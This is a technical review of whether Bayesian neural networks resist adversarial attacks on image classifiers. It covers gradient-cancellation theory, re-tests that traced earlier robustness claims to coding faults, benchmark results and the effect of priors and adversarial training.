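| 512 | 0.123 | 0.048 | 0.013 |

The HMC networks had much smaller off-manifold gradients, as the theory predicts. But widening the ordinary network also reduced its gradient by a factor of 3.5, without Bayesian averaging. At 512 units, the HMC network's gradient was 2.6 to 9 times smaller than the ordinary network's, depending on the noise setting. The gradient along the manifold stayed at 1.2 to 1.3 in the HMC networks at every width.

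Images do not form a linear subspace. If images of digits did, the average of a 3 and a 7 would be another possible digit, but it is a blur. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that cancellation should still often hold approximately, because with many kernels only nearby training images affect a prediction, and a curved surface is almost flat over short distances. This is plausible where training images are dense, but they don't prove it.

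Approximate posteriors may also lack the symmetry needed for cancellation. In the two-value example, w₂ has to be negative as often as it is positive. MC dropout keeps or removes a weight but never flips its sign, so a weight of 0.8 has a positive average. The average is zero only if training has shrunk the weight itself to zero. In mean-field inference, the data have no effect on w₂, so only the KL term pulls its mean towards zero. If the designers weaken that term or stop training early, the mean stays close to its random starting value.

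Ordinary training can also produce this symmetry. Without weight decay, it never changes w₂ in this example, so the average of w₂ over many networks with random starting weights would also be zero. Yet FGSM and PGD both succeeded when Bortolussi and colleagues attacked a deep ensemble, which averages separately trained ordinary networks. A small ensemble leaves a lot of noise in the average, but the result makes it less likely that this kind of symmetry alone protects a network on MNIST.

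Even perfect cancellation at the clean image is a fact about one point. Suppose that moving a distance t off the manifold changes the mean prediction for the true class to

$$\bar p(t) = 0.95 - 100\,t^2$$

The slope at t = 0 is zero, so it gives FGSM no direction to step in. But at t = 0.07 the mean prediction is 0.46, so a two-class network gives the wrong answer. PGD with a random start could begin at t = 0.01, where the slope is −2, and follow the gradient down. Nearly every point PGD visits is off the manifold, where the theorem does not apply.

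In some ideal cases, the protection extends beyond the data manifold. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale s, moving a distance t perpendicular to a flat manifold multiplies the average score by exp(−t²/2s²). This factor is always positive, so the score shrinks but never changes sign. The theorem does not guarantee this for networks in general.

### The experiments behind the claim

Carbone and colleagues tested the theory on two networks with about 95% accuracy on MNIST, one trained with HMC and the other with variational inference. The gradient's components shrank as they averaged over more draws, and settled near zero at around 100.

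This is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging noisy gradients shortens the result even when the mean gradient has not cancelled. FGSM also works with a tiny gradient, as long as its signs are right. The researchers make this second point themselves, so they compared real attacks with a random one that moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget. They used 500 images, a budget of 0.1, 250 draws and 15 PGD steps.

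| Network | Accuracy, random noise (%) | Accuracy, FGSM (%) | Accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

In three of the four rows, random noise did more damage than either attack. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. Random noise within the budget cut accuracy to 85.0%, so the network's robust accuracy is at most that. Accuracy under PGD was 97.0% only because PGD failed to find damaging perturbations within the budget.

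Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of gradient masking, including random search finding adversarial images where gradient attacks do not, and one-step attacks beating iterative ones. FGSM, which takes one step, beat the iterative PGD in three rows, but with 500 images, only the gap for the variational network on FashionMNIST is large enough to be meaningful.

The 2020 study also trained more than 1,000 networks with different settings and measured how far FGSM moved their mean predictions. The more accurate HMC networks were also more robust, while the ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. The variational networks mostly behaved like the ordinary ones. Because each training method had its own budget, these results cannot show which method is most robust.

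Bortolussi and colleagues later published new results for networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. They used attack budgets of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST, with 50 draws per gradient, and added the Carlini–Wagner attack, another iterative gradient method.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | Carlini–Wagner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
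| MNIST, variational | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| FashionMNIST, ordinary | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

PGD now beats FGSM in every row, as a working attack should. The variational result on MNIST under PGD is 50.8%, compared with 93.8% in 2020 at the same budget, though the two networks differ. The HMC network still looks much more robust than the ordinary one, but its clean accuracy is seven percentage points lower. The attack still follows the expected-loss gradient, which can miss images that an attack on the mean prediction would find.

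They also tried ZOO, an attack that estimates each slope by querying the network at slightly different images and comparing the results. ZOO was less effective against the variational networks than against the ordinary ones, and least effective against HMC. This makes simple coding errors in the gradient calculation a less likely explanation. But ZOO still depends on local slopes, so it can fail in the same way as gradient attacks if the network's output is flat near the image or the computer rounds its probabilities to exactly 1.

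### The re-test

Feng and colleagues reviewed and corrected the public code behind the original claim, and attacked HMC and variational networks on MNIST with 40-step PGD.

| Network | Reported, FGSM (%) | Re-test, FGSM (%) | Reported, PGD (%) | Re-test, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

Clean accuracy was 95.89% for the HMC network and 97.35% for the variational one, so both were working classifiers.

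The re-test used a budget of 0.3, three times the original 0.1, and more PGD steps. Ordinary networks also fail almost completely at 0.3. The drop from 97.0% to 2.19% therefore reflects both the larger budget and the corrected attack, and it can't show how robust the same HMC network would be at 0.1. It does show that the network has no meaningful robustness at 0.3, the usual MNIST budget.

Other results show the effect of the coding faults more clearly, because the budget stayed the same. For the defence by Zhang and colleagues, Feng and colleagues removed a doubled softmax, attacked the mean prediction of 20 draws instead of a single draw, and reduced a very large PGD step.

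| Budget on MNIST | Attack | Original code (%) | Corrected code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | FGSM | 44.23 | 24.04 |
| 0.16 | PGD, 15 steps | 11.38 | 4.22 |
| 0.3 | FGSM | 25.30 | 8.63 |
| 0.3 | PGD, 15 steps | 3.64 | 0.04 |

They also found that the code for a later study by Wicker and colleagues applied softmax twice and averaged gradients. They report that, at a perturbation budget of 0.1, these errors raised the apparent robust accuracy of an HMC network on FashionMNIST from around 6% to 40%.

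Feng and colleagues accept the theoretical analysis in the infinite limit, but they dispute the experiments and doubt that the theory explains anything observed in finite networks. The revised paper by Bortolussi and colleagues does not cite the re-test or respond to its criticisms. Its lower figures are more believable than the originals, but they do not settle how well the HMC network would withstand an attack on the mean prediction at 0.1.

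### How the gradients disappeared

One fault was the doubled softmax, which treats the network's probabilities as if they were raw scores. If q is the vector of probabilities for ten classes, the attack software computes

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{q_y}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}} = -q_y + \log\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{q_j}$$

This loss is −1 + log(e + 9), or about 1.46, when the network is certain and right, and log(e + 9), or about 2.46, when it is certain and wrong. The correct loss would range from zero to infinity.

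With two classes and a single mean prediction, the second softmax changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so FGSM would take the same step in exact arithmetic. With ten classes, the direction changes too. The second softmax also removes the strong gradient that cross-entropy normally gives when the network is confidently wrong. If the attacker averages gradients over draws, this changes how much each draw contributes to the average.

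Very large scores can make the computed gradient exactly zero. Suppose a two-class network scores the true class 150 higher than the wrong one. The wrong class's probability is then about e⁻¹⁵⁰, or 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The gradient of the loss is proportional to that probability, so it is also zero. If the software computes the wrong class's probability by subtracting a stored probability from 1, the gradient becomes zero at a score difference of only about 17.

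Scores were probably this large from the start of training. The variational code draws each weight's initial mean from a standard Gaussian. With weights that large, a network with one hidden layer of 512 units would typically produce scores well above 100 on an MNIST digit.

Feng and colleagues obtained a usable gradient by dividing the scores by 100 during the attack. A margin of 150 becomes 1.5, and the wrong class gets a probability of 0.18. Rescaling can change the mean prediction because confident draws lose some of their influence, so Feng and colleagues used the rescaled network only to build the perturbations and tested the perturbed images on the original network.

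Numerical faults of this kind produce what Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong. They distinguish these from stochastic gradients, which are misleading if the attacker samples the randomness only once. A Bayesian network can have both problems, but averaging more draws only helps with stochastic gradients.

### Telling cancellation from masking

A tiny averaged gradient fits both explanations, so an evaluator needs tests on which they differ.

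| Test | If the gradients really cancel | If numerical faults mask them |
|---|---|---|
| Measure each draw's gradient | Long, though the average is short | Zero or close to it |
| Attack one fixed draw | Fools that draw | Often fails even on that draw |
| Transfer those images to the mean prediction | Mostly fails | Often works once the gradients are repaired |
| Add random noise at full budget | Rarely changes the answer | May do more damage than PGD |
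| Raise the budget | Accuracy falls to chance or below | Accuracy may stay high |

Measuring the gradients takes the least work. Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring them throughout the attack and say they should never vanish. But if the gradients truly cancelled, their average would vanish, so the evaluator also has to record the gradient from each draw. If the average is only noise around zero, going from 100 draws to 400 should halve its length. If its length levels off instead, a real mean gradient remains and the attacker can use it. Dropout should stay on during these tests, but normalisation layers should stay fixed in their test-time state so that other images in the batch don't affect the result.

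Under the theorem, every single draw can still be vulnerable. If PGD cannot fool a single draw at the usual budget, Bayesian averaging can't be the reason, and the cause is probably the attack code or the size of the scores. Transferring an attack from a single network is useful because no averaging is involved in computing its gradient. When gradients shrank in a dropout network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, Feng and colleagues first attacked it with dropout off and then continued the attack with dropout on, which reduced its accuracy to 2%.

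Enlarging the budget tests the attack because any classifier must fail once the budget is large enough. An l-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image grey, so if accuracy is still high there, the attack is broken. Athalye and colleagues' remaining symptom is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, which is a reason to run gradient-free attacks too. These attacks work better on a fixed set of, say, 100 draws, because the mean prediction then stays the same between queries. The evaluator should still test the finished images on new draws.

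If PGD still fails, Feng and colleagues recommend AutoAttack, which has a version for randomised models that averages gradients over repeated passes. If each pass uses one draw, this attacks the expected loss. To attack the averaged prediction instead, each pass should return the mean prediction over many draws, p̄. The evaluator should supply log p̄, because AutoAttack takes raw scores and the softmax of log p̄ is p̄.

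## Bayesian networks trained on clean images under attack

Most Bayesian networks are trained on clean images only, so any resistance to attack must come from the distribution over their weights. Two studies in 2021 reported that variational Bayesian networks of this kind resisted attacks much better than ordinary ones, but a larger benchmark in 2024 found no meaningful difference. Most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers built their attacks.

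### Six networks, two of them trained on attacks

Uchendu and colleagues compared six networks. They designed BNN-DenseNet and BDAV themselves and took BayesianVGG from the code of Liu and colleagues.

| Network | Architecture | Weights | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | VGG16 | Fixed | Clean |
| DenseNet | DenseNet121 | Fixed | Clean |
| BayesianVGG | VGG16 | Mean-field | Clean |
| BNN-DenseNet | DenseNet121 | Mean-field | Clean |
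| Adv-DenseNet | DenseNet121 | Fixed | Attacked |
| BDAV | DenseNet121 | Mean-field | Attacked |

They generated the training images for the two adversarially trained networks with 10 steps of l-infinity PGD at a budget of 0.03. They multiplied BDAV's KL term by 0.1. For BayesianVGG and BNN-DenseNet they set "the variance and mean" to 0.15 each, although elsewhere they describe a Gaussian centred on zero. If the 0.15 refers to the prior, these networks also lacked the symmetry between positive and negative weights on which the argument for cancelling gradients depends.

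They trained and tested each network on CIFAR-10 and on FGVC-Aircraft, a set of 10,000 aircraft photographs, which they sorted into 30 classes by manufacturer. They used five attacks:

| Attack | Budgets | Steps | Ensemble size |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity FGSM | 0 to 0.07 | 1 | – |
| l-infinity PGD | 0 to 0.07 | 10 and 40 | – |
| l2 PGD | 0 to 4 | 10 and 40 | – |
| EOT-FGSM (l-infinity) | 0 to 0.07 | 1 | 30 |
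| EOT-PGD (l-infinity) | 0 to 0.07 | 40 | 30 |

They also ran l-infinity PGD for between 10 and 100 steps at a fixed budget of 0.03.

Uchendu and colleagues report that BNN-DenseNet was more robust on CIFAR-10 than both ordinary networks and BayesianVGG. On the aircraft photographs, at least one of the Bayesian networks trained on clean images clearly beat both ordinary networks under every attack except 10-step l2 PGD. BDAV did better than Adv-DenseNet on both datasets, by a wide margin on the aircraft, and its accuracy fell slowly and almost linearly as the attack budget grew. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that DenseNet's many connections make it robust and that Bayesian inference amplifies this robustness.

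### How much of this ranking to believe

The results appear only as curves, so readers cannot check the size of most of the gaps. Feng and colleagues found no public code for the study. They describe the gain over ordinary networks as marginal and the gain from combining Bayesian weights with adversarial training as small.

The comparison between BDAV and Adv-DenseNet on CIFAR-10 favours Bayesian weights less than the overall ranking suggests. The two curves cross at a perturbation budget of 0.03, and BDAV is ahead only beyond that point. Both networks were trained at that budget, which is almost the same as the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10.

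BDAV's slow decline could also mean that the gradients were becoming less useful to the attack. Attacks with larger perturbation budgets would have tested this, but Uchendu and colleagues stopped at 0.07, only about 18 of 255 brightness levels.

On the aircraft dataset, BDAV had the highest clean accuracy of the six networks, at 58.6%. This is surprising because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but the dataset is small, and random weights and attacked images may both have prevented overfitting. BDAV's high clean accuracy makes the results under attack harder to interpret, because a network that starts several points ahead on clean images can stay ahead under attack without being any harder to fool. A fairer comparison would count only the images each network classified correctly before the attack.

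The EOT results are hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, the EOT attacks did about as much damage as the plain ones, which Uchendu and colleagues think may be due to the dataset. There are at least two other possibilities:

- The draws' gradients agreed, so averaging them added nothing. In that case the random weights weren't hiding much from the attacker either.
- The ensemble consisted of 30 transformed images and not 30 weight draws, as their description of EOT suggests.

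The ordinary networks' weights aren't random, so averaging over weight draws can't change the attack on them. If the EOT and plain curves for VGG or DenseNet differ by more than a random start could explain, the code must have been transforming the images.

If the code also followed the printed PGD formula, which clips around the current iterate, the attacks were stronger than stated. Transforming the images would weaken the EOT attacks, so the overall direction of the error in the curves is unknown.

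Uchendu and colleagues also suggest considering the running time of EOT-PGD when judging robustness, since the attack took about 10 days on CIFAR-10 and 53 days on the aircraft images. This is a real obstacle for an evaluator, but hardly for an attacker, who may need to attack only one image. If the 10 days covered all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the attack took less than a minute and a half per image.

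### Attacks built on a different network

Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported much larger gains. They used German traffic signs in 43 classes and satellite images with or without a plane. All their networks followed the VGG16 design. Some were Bayesian in every layer, and others only in the final classification layers. They trained networks with several versions of variational inference, which gave similar results. The table shows their Bayes by Backprop networks at an l-infinity budget of 0.10.

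| Network | Signs, FGSM (%) | Signs, PGD (%) | Planes, FGSM (%) | Planes, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.79 | 2.43 | 45.44 | 1.81 |
| Bayesian in every layer | 59.96 | 78.78 | 58.51 | 28.43 |
| Bayesian in the final layers only | 57.13 | 76.47 | 59.74 | 22.58 |

Pang and colleagues generated every adversarial image on the ordinary network and then showed the same images to the Bayesian networks. This is a white-box attack on the ordinary network but only a transfer attack on the Bayesian ones, so the rise from 2% to 79% under PGD is less remarkable than it would be if the attacks had targeted the Bayesian networks. The attacker never used a Bayesian network's gradient and so didn't need to choose how many draws to average.

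The results resemble those of a transfer attack. PGD was far stronger than FGSM against the network used to compute the perturbations, but on the traffic signs it was weaker than FGSM against every Bayesian network. Iterated perturbations tend to overfit to the network they are computed on. PGD also made smaller changes on average, with a largest pixel change of 0.056 compared with 0.071 for FGSM.

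The experiment did not include a second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, as a control. Adversarial images built on one network usually lose some of their effect on another, Bayesian or not. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the gain came from Bayesian inference and how much from testing the images on a different network. The networks with random weights only in their final layers did nearly as well as the fully Bayesian ones. Pang and colleagues take this as a sign that a Bayesian classifier is enough, but it could also mean that the amount of randomness had little effect on the result.

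Even so, the plane results are bad for the Bayesian networks. Images that weren't designed for these networks pushed their accuracy below 30%, when random guessing between the two classes would give 50%. A white-box attack could only lower accuracy further.

### A regularised network and a step size of 10,000

In the same year, Zhang and colleagues tried to make Bayesian networks more robust by adding to the training objective a penalty based on the spectral norm of the weights, which is the most that a layer can stretch its input. This is reasonable because a layer that stretches its input less also stretches an attacker's perturbation less.

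Besides the doubled softmax, their PGD attack computed each gradient from a single randomly sampled network and used a very large step size. Feng and colleagues give the step size as 10,000 in their text, but the code they reprint has 100,000.

Either way, each step moves the pixels to the ends of their allowed range, overwriting the previous step. The 15-step attack is therefore roughly FGSM with a badly chosen starting point, because the final image depends almost entirely on the signs of the last gradient, which the code computed from one draw at a corner of the allowed region.

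Feng and colleagues retrained a small fully connected version of the network on MNIST and set the PGD step size to a tenth of the perturbation budget. Under this corrected attack, robust accuracy was 4.22% at a budget of 0.16, where Zhang and colleagues had claimed the largest benefit, and 0.04% at 0.3. Robust accuracy at these budgets had been low even under the faulty attack. Feng and colleagues conclude that the penalty gives no significant gain.

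### The 2024 benchmark

Feng and colleagues found faults in the earlier experiments and ran their own, with HMC, MC dropout, mean-field variational inference and FSVI. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ResNet-18 on those two datasets and CIFAR-10. Each step of every attack followed the gradient of the mean prediction over 10 draws, and PGD took 40 steps.

The table shows one dataset for each architecture, with a budget of 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The networks had similar clean accuracy, about 92% to 93% on FashionMNIST and 93% to 95% on CIFAR-10.

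| Inference method | FashionMNIST, small network, FGSM (%) | FashionMNIST, small network, PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, FGSM (%) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.73 | 8.02 | 23.95 | 4.74 |
| HMC | 32.79 | 6.73 | – | – |
| MC dropout | 18.45 | 5.37 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
| Mean-field | 13.95 | 5.50 | 37.17 | 5.25 |
| FSVI | 23.93 | 5.45 | 43.85 | 5.18 |

PGD reduced the accuracy of every network in the table to less than the 10% expected from random guessing. On FashionMNIST, the ordinary network was slightly more accurate than all four Bayesian ones. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other, which is less than the 2.27-point uncertainty in the mean-field figure.

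Results on MNIST were similar. Under PGD, all but one of the networks classified at most 1.10% of images correctly. The MC dropout ResNet-18 is listed at 5.20%, but this is probably a typing error, since its FGSM figure is the same as the small MC dropout network's, and 5.20 is exactly ten times that network's PGD figure of 0.52.

Ten draws per step is not many. Using too few draws weakens an attack, so the number would be a serious concern if the networks had withstood the attack, but it can't explain why the attack succeeded. Feng and colleagues say they saw no need for more draws, and they skipped AutoAttack for the same reason.

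### Why the FGSM column misleads

The PGD results show that the ranking of methods under FGSM on CIFAR-10 is not evidence of their robustness. Under FGSM, FSVI kept 43.85% accuracy and the ordinary network kept 23.95%, with the other two methods in between. Taken alone, these figures suggest that Bayesian inference helps and that better inference helps more.

A single successful attack within the budget shows that a network isn't robust on an image. Against FSVI, FGSM missed an adversarial image that existed within the budget for at least 38.67% of the test images (43.85 minus 5.18). Against the ordinary network, it missed one for at least 19.21%. The gap between the two networks in the FGSM column therefore comes almost entirely from how often FGSM missed.

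Feng and colleagues don't investigate why FGSM missed more often on FSVI. There are two likely reasons:

- The loss may curve more sharply around the image, so that a full-size step along the initial gradient overshoots.
- The gradient may be noisier. FGSM had only 10 draws to determine its single direction, while PGD used 400 over its whole run. If FSVI's draws disagree more than those of the other networks, FGSM would be aimed worse at it.

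An evaluator could easily test both explanations by repeating FGSM with 100 draws and by trying several smaller steps in the same direction. If the smaller steps succeed where the full step failed, overshooting caused the failure.

The ranking under FGSM is inconsistent. With the small network on FashionMNIST, the ordinary network ranked first, and FSVI was almost 11 points behind. Mean-field inference ranked last there but second on CIFAR-10. If the FGSM results reflected an effect of Bayesian inference, the ranking should not depend so heavily on the architecture and dataset.

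### Would smaller budgets have told a different story?

A defender of Bayesian networks could object that these budgets are too large to reveal a modest advantage, because every network fails under them. A Bayesian network might still withstand perturbations of half the size better than an ordinary one.

Feng and colleagues repeated the attacks over a range of smaller budgets while varying the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. For each method, they plotted the highest and lowest robust accuracy these settings produced. The Bayesian networks had no marked advantage at any budget.

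They also found that robust accuracy varies a lot with the random seed and training settings at small budgets, but hardly at all at the largest budget. A modest small-budget lead for one Bayesian network over one ordinary network in the earlier studies could therefore be luck. A convincing claim would need several training runs of each, with the settings tuned equally hard for both.

### How far the HMC result goes

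HMC matters more than the other methods in the benchmark because the theoretical case for robustness assumes draws from the exact posterior. A mean-field network might fail because of its approximation, but that explanation is less plausible for the HMC network, whose accuracy on MNIST was only 0.57% under PGD. According to Feng and colleagues, a 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis by Arno Blaas had already found no difference in robustness between an HMC network and an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

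The evidence is limited to small networks. Feng and colleagues say their HMC network has only about 100,000 weights and that the robustness of larger HMC networks is an open question. Even this size is uncertain, because the convolutional network listed in their appendix would have more than 400,000 weights. Either they used a smaller version for HMC or the 100,000 figure is imprecise.

The short sampling run is a bigger concern. The MNIST experiment used only 10,000 training images, discarded only the first 100 draws, and took 20 steps of size 0.001 per draw. With random pushes of the usual strength, and ignoring the pull of the data, a weight would move by only about 0.02 between draws, or about 0.2 over 100 draws if the pushes are independent. The chain may therefore have stayed near its starting point and never visited other regions of the posterior. If so, the 100 draws were near-copies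 of a single network and would probably fail much as an ordinary network does.

The benchmark shows that HMC gives no protection when run within the practical limits of a single machine. The result is weaker evidence about the true posterior, even for a network of this size. This caveat doesn't apply to the three other methods, because they were tested as people use them.

### Can a better prior help?

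The posterior depends on the prior as well as the data, so a prior that favours smoother networks might produce more robust ones. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by changing the variance of a Gaussian prior. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant L of a function g, which limits how fast its output can change:

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

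Suppose the network's mean probability for each class has Lipschitz constant L. If the true class's probability exceeds every other class's by more than 2Lε, no perturbation of size ε can change the predicted class, because the true class's probability can fall by at most Lε and any other's can rise by at most Lε. A small enough L therefore guarantees robustness, as long as the lead doesn't shrink with it.

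For a fully connected network with D layers, Blaas and Roberts prove that the average over draws has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$L = k^D \prod_{l=1}^{D} \mathbb{E}\big[\|W^l\|\big]$$

where W^l is the weight matrix of layer l and k is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is 1 for the common ReLU function. Smaller weights give a smaller bound. They also show that lowering the prior variance lowers this bound for a mean-field posterior.

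They trained small networks with three hidden layers on 5,000 images and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.1. They used 100 draws for predictions, but the main text doesn't say how many draws the attacks averaged over. The results are averages over five random seeds.

| Prior variance | MNIST, clean (%) | MNIST, loss under attack | MNIST, PGD (%) | FashionMNIST, clean (%) | FashionMNIST, loss under attack | FashionMNIST, PGD (%) |
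|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 8.8 |
| 0.1 | 94.5 | 3.6 | 23.6 | 83.4 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 30.9 | 82.7 | 19.0 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 93.3 | 18.5 | 20.5 | 80.5 | 17.5 | 8.8 |

A prior variance of 0.01 was so small that the network learned nothing and made the same prediction for every image. Its loss was 2.3, or log 10, which is the loss of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. No attack could change its prediction, so it was perfectly robust by one measure.

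Among the networks that learned, a smaller variance reduced the loss under attack in most cases but didn't reliably improve accuracy. On MNIST, reducing the variance from 10 to 0.1 cut the measured l-infinity Lipschitz constant to about an eighth but raised robust accuracy by only three percentage points. The network with the intermediate variance did best. Feng and colleagues describe a trade-off in which small priors give robustness but can't fit the data. This matches the results for the extreme variance of 0.01 but not the rest of the table.

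Blaas and Roberts suggest that the prior may also change the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, which would offset the gain from a smaller Lipschitz constant. They doubt this explanation because the loss under attack mostly moved with the Lipschitz constant, but the loss would do so even if robustness stayed the same. Dividing all of a network's raw scores by 10 also divides their Lipschitz constant and the gaps between them by 10. If the network uses a single set of weights, its answers stay the same and exactly the same attacks succeed. Yet the loss on those attacks drops sharply, because the network is less confident in its wrong answers. The margin explanation is therefore still a good one, and a falling loss is poor evidence of robustness.

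The measured Lipschitz constant can also miss steep slopes close to an image, which are the ones an attacker uses. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over pairs of test images, and two test images are usually much further apart than an image and its attacked version.

### Newer priors and newer tests

*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) uses a prior that divides a fixed amount of variance among each hidden unit's incoming weights. A few weights get most of the variance and the rest shrink towards zero. This could help against l-infinity attacks, whose effect on a linear unit grows with the sum of the magnitudes of its weights.

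They tested this on a table of medical measurements instead of images. The task was to tell malignant from benign breast tumours using 30 features. The dataset had 569 cases in total, and the network had 16 hidden units. A network this small allows proper HMC, and they ran four chains of 1,000 draws each after a warm-up of the same length. They compared their two new priors with a Gaussian and with the horseshoe, an established prior that also shrinks most weights to near zero.

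One study measured robustness by running FGSM on each of 100 posterior draws separately and recording whether the predicted class changed. An outcome counted as safe if the class never changed, unsafe if it always did and partially safe otherwise.

| Prior | Safe (%) | Partially safe (%) | Unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 58.3 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| Horseshoe | 58.3 | 39.5 | 2.2 |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 62.7 | 34.0 | 3.3 |
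| Dirichlet Student's t | 76.1 | 21.1 | 2.9 |

All three shrinking priors had far fewer unsafe outcomes than the Gaussian, and the Dirichlet Student's t prior had the most safe outcomes. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that the prior matters, but it applies to individual networks drawn from the posterior, not to their average. Each draw was attacked with its own perturbation, which is easier than finding a single perturbation that works on enough draws to fool the mean prediction. The mean prediction could therefore be safer than these figures suggest.

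However, the test used only FGSM, which gave a false ranking in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Running PGD on the mean prediction would take little time with networks this small, and would show whether the Dirichlet priors make the classifier more robust or just harder to fool with a single gradient step.

Short attacks are still common in other recent tests. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares a Bayesian network with an ordinary one, an ensemble and a network that predicts sets of classes, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST under FGSM, the Bayesian network had the highest accuracy at small budgets, but its accuracy dropped sharply at larger ones. The PGD attack took 10 steps of 1/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 10/255, or about 0.04, from its starting point. That is enough to reach the edge of the usual CIFAR-10 budget but only about 13% of the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. A network could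 do well in such a test on MNIST just because the attack's steps were too few and too small to change the image much.

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) uses longer attacks on variational networks, with 50 steps of l2 PGD. It also uses a version of an attack by Feng and colleagues, with 25 steps targeting the prediction and 25 targeting its uncertainty. However, most of the networks it tests were trained with attacked images.

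## Bayesian networks trained on adversarial images

According to Feng and colleagues, adversarial training is the only defence whose robustness results have held up over time. It works on ordinary networks, so a Bayesian version has to beat an ordinary network trained just as carefully on attacked images. Uchendu and colleagues' BDAV was one attempt at a Bayesian version. The best-known is Adv-BNN, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018.

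### How Adv-BNN combines the two methods

Ordinary adversarial training alternates between attacking the current network and adjusting its weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Liu and colleagues do the same with a mean-field network, in which each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ = eˢ. They replace every training image in the ELBO with its worst allowed version:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mu, s) = \sum_i \min_{\|x'_i - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x'_i, w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

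The minimum is outside the average over weights. The attacker therefore gets one perturbation per image, which has to work against the distribution as a whole. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Attack a batch of images with PGD, sampling one new set of weights at every PGD step.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and sample another set of weights, w = μ + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise.
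3. Compute the cross-entropy loss of that single network on the attacked images, and add the down-weighted KL term.
4. Update μ and s along the gradient.

If ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives the gradients for each weight:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\,\sigma z$$

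The KL term also has a gradient of σ²/σ₀² − 1 with respect to s, where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior. Minimizing this term therefore widens any weight distribution narrower than the prior. Minimizing the cross-entropy usually narrows the distribution, because noisy weights cause more mistakes.

The inner attack tries to maximize the expected loss. This objective is safe for training, though it can be the wrong one for testing a network. By Jensen's inequality, the expected loss is never smaller than the loss of the mean prediction, so keeping the worst-case expected loss low also limits the loss of the mean prediction under attack. This argument only works if the inner attack gets close to the worst case, and PGD with one draw per step often doesn't.

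### The reported gains

Liu and colleagues tested Adv-BNN against l-infinity PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets, STL-10 and ImageNet-143. STL-10 has larger photographs, 96 × 96 pixels, but only 5,000 for training. ImageNet-143 is a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes and about 126 training images per class. They used VGG networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 and a smaller network for STL-10.

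| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary, adversarially trained (%) | Adv-BNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3 | 18.6 |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2 | 59.9 |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| STL-10 | 0.07 | 7.0 | 21.1 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.02 | 7.5 | 24.6 |

The same experiments showed, as Liu and colleagues state, that Bayesian weights alone did not make a network more robust. Their transfer tests support this. The researchers attacked one network, showed the resulting images to another, and measured the damage as a share of what attacking the second network directly would have done. The share was about 85% in both directions between an undefended ordinary network and a Bayesian one trained on clean images, so the two had largely the same weaknesses. It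 was only 50% to 60% among the adversarially trained network, Adv-BNN and an earlier defence that adds noise inside the network.

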